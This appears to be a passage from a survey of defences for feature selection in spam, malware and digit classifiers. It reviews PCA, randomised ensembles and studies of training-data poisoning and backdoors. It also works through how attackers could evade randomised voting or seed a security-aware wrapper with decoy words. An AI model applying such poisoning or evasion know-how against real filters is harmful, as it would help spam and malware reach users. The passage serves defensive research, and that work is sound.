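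The method takes little compute because it needs only one calculation on the training data and no simulated attacks. However, it doesn't reduce the number of features a spammer or malware writer can manipulate. Every component is a sum over all 784 pixels, so the system still has to measure them all, and the attacker can still change any of them. It does shrink the set of changes that affect the score.

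Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a milder version that keeps every component but shrinks those with little variation. Using them then takes even larger weights, which training penalises. In a test on the small neural network, this worked at least as well as removing them. A single-step attack with an L2 budget of 1.5 succeeded 72% of the time without a defence, 39% with 40 components and 34% with the milder version. Accuracy was also slightly higher than with 40 components, at 97.3%.

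### Many classifiers on different subsets

A designer can also train several classifiers on different subsets of the features and let some of them vote. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (2024) builds on the wrapper of Zhang and colleagues. Forward selection produces a series of subsets, each with one more feature than the last, and the method trains a classifier on each. For each input, it picks an odd number of these classifiers at random and takes a majority vote. The random choice is meant to leave the attacker unsure where the decision boundary lies.

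Once the wrapper has run, the extra classifiers need little more computation. But the selection has to continue until it has used every feature, so the run takes as long as possible. The paper reports better robustness and comparable accuracy on spam, malware and handwritten digits, in tests that include attackers with full knowledge of the model.

The subsets overlap heavily. The first feature chosen is in all of them and the second is in all but one, so an attacker who changes the features chosen first affects nearly every voter. Randomness also gives less protection if the attacker can try again. Suppose an altered email fools 60% of a large pool of classifiers, and three of them vote. The email fools at least two of the three about 65% of the time. If each attempt draws three new voters, sending the email three times gets at least one copy through about 96% of the time.

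Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, choose the subsets without simulating attacks. They start with a trained classifier and give each feature two scores. Importance is the feature's share of the total permutation importance of all features. For robustness, they add a little random noise to each feature in turn, instead of shuffling its values, and subtract the feature's share of the total change in accuracy from 1. A feature's resilience is the sum of the two scores. Half of the subsets take the features with the highest resilience, a quarter those with the highest importance, and a quarter those with the highest robustness.

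The resilience score gives the same value to a feature that accounts for 30% of the importance and 30% of the sensitivity to noise (0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0) and a feature that the classifier ignores completely (0 + 1 = 1.0). Random noise also represents an attacker poorly, because an attacker chooses the direction of each change and may be unable to change some features.

The method then adds noise to the training data, trains one classifier per subset, and randomly picks about a third of the classifiers to use for each input. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues tested it on 600 artificial samples with ten features. The attacker could only submit inputs and see the resulting labels, and searched for the decision boundary along different directions. The table shows the effect of leaving out one part of the method at a time.

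| Classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% |
| Ensemble, without the feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |
| Ensemble, without random choice of voters | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| Ensemble, without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% |
| Complete ensemble | 96.5% | 32.5% |

Feature selection made the largest difference of the three parts, but the ensemble cut the attack's success rate by almost half even without it. Removing the random choice of voters raised the rate by only three percentage points, so unpredictability contributed little. The attack may also have been badly suited to the ensemble, because it is meant for classifiers in which one of the two classes forms a convex region, and a combination of several classifiers need not have one.

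Scoring the features takes little computation because it reuses the existing classifier, and accuracy rose slightly in this test. But Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the ensemble, and they acknowledge that they used only artificial data and did not compare their method with other robust methods. The test also used just ten features, so it is weak evidence of how the method would work for classifiers that use hundreds or thousands.

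### Attacks on the selection itself

All these methods use training data to choose which features to keep, so an attacker who can add to those data may influence the choice. For instance, many spam filters learn from emails that users have labelled, and a spammer can open an account and label emails.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, tested this on PDF files with the usual 114 keywords. They attacked Lasso, ridge regression (which uses an L2 penalty) and the elastic net, which combines the two. The attacker adds a file to the training set, calculates how changing its keyword counts would affect the retrained classifier's error, and adjusts the counts to increase that error. With several files, the attacker adjusts them in turn until the error stops rising.

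The clean training set had 300 files. When poisoned files made up 20% of the data, Lasso's error on new files rose from about 2% to about 20%, and the errors of the other two methods rose slightly less. An attacker who had only a surrogate training set did about as well as one who had the real set.

Feature selection broke down at a much lower level of poisoning than accuracy did. Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 keywords, out of 114, chosen with and without poisoning. Two random sets of 30 share about 8 keywords on average, and the stability measure they used is zero at that overlap. With less than 5% of the data poisoned, or about 15 files, Lasso's choice was already close to random.

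Xiao and colleagues conclude that the attacker can control the selection almost at will, which goes further than their results. Their attack was designed to increase the error, and it disrupted the selection without steering it towards particular keywords. They also describe, but did not test, a more worrying attack that combines poisoning with evasion. The attacker poisons the data so that the designer selects features that are easy to change, then exploits those features at test time.

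Ridge regression resisted poisoning best. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because it keeps more features and spreads the weight more evenly, so each poisoned file has less influence. Their explanation resembles the redundancy argument about evasion, and it is a reason to be careful with methods that keep very few features. But poisoned data can still distort the weights when a model uses all the features.

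Liu and Ditzler note that the attack's poisoned files were easy to detect in later experiments, and that other researchers responded by making the files resemble harmless ones. Liu and Ditzler themselves poisoned filter methods, including mRMR, on 16 datasets, and found that poison designed for one method also worked on others. A designer therefore can't avoid such attacks just by switching from Lasso to a filter.

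Cruder poisoning may do less harm. Meymani and Razavi-Far flipped the labels of 5% or 15% of the training samples, choosing samples near the boundary. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor by adding a small constant to every second feature in 20% of the training samples and giving those samples the label the attacker wanted. Using fewer features slightly reduced the damage for most classifiers, though the random forest was the main exception. But an attack that only flips labels isn't designed to mislead the feature selection. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, random label flips did far less damage than optimised files.

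Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Liu and Ditzler attacked a wrapper that takes security into account. Such a wrapper may have another weak point, because it estimates how hard evasion would be from the malicious samples in its training data. A spammer could send many messages that all contain the same ten unusual words. A filter that counts those words would seem accurate and hard to evade, since a spammer would seem to have to remove several of them. The spammer could then leave all ten out of the real campaign.
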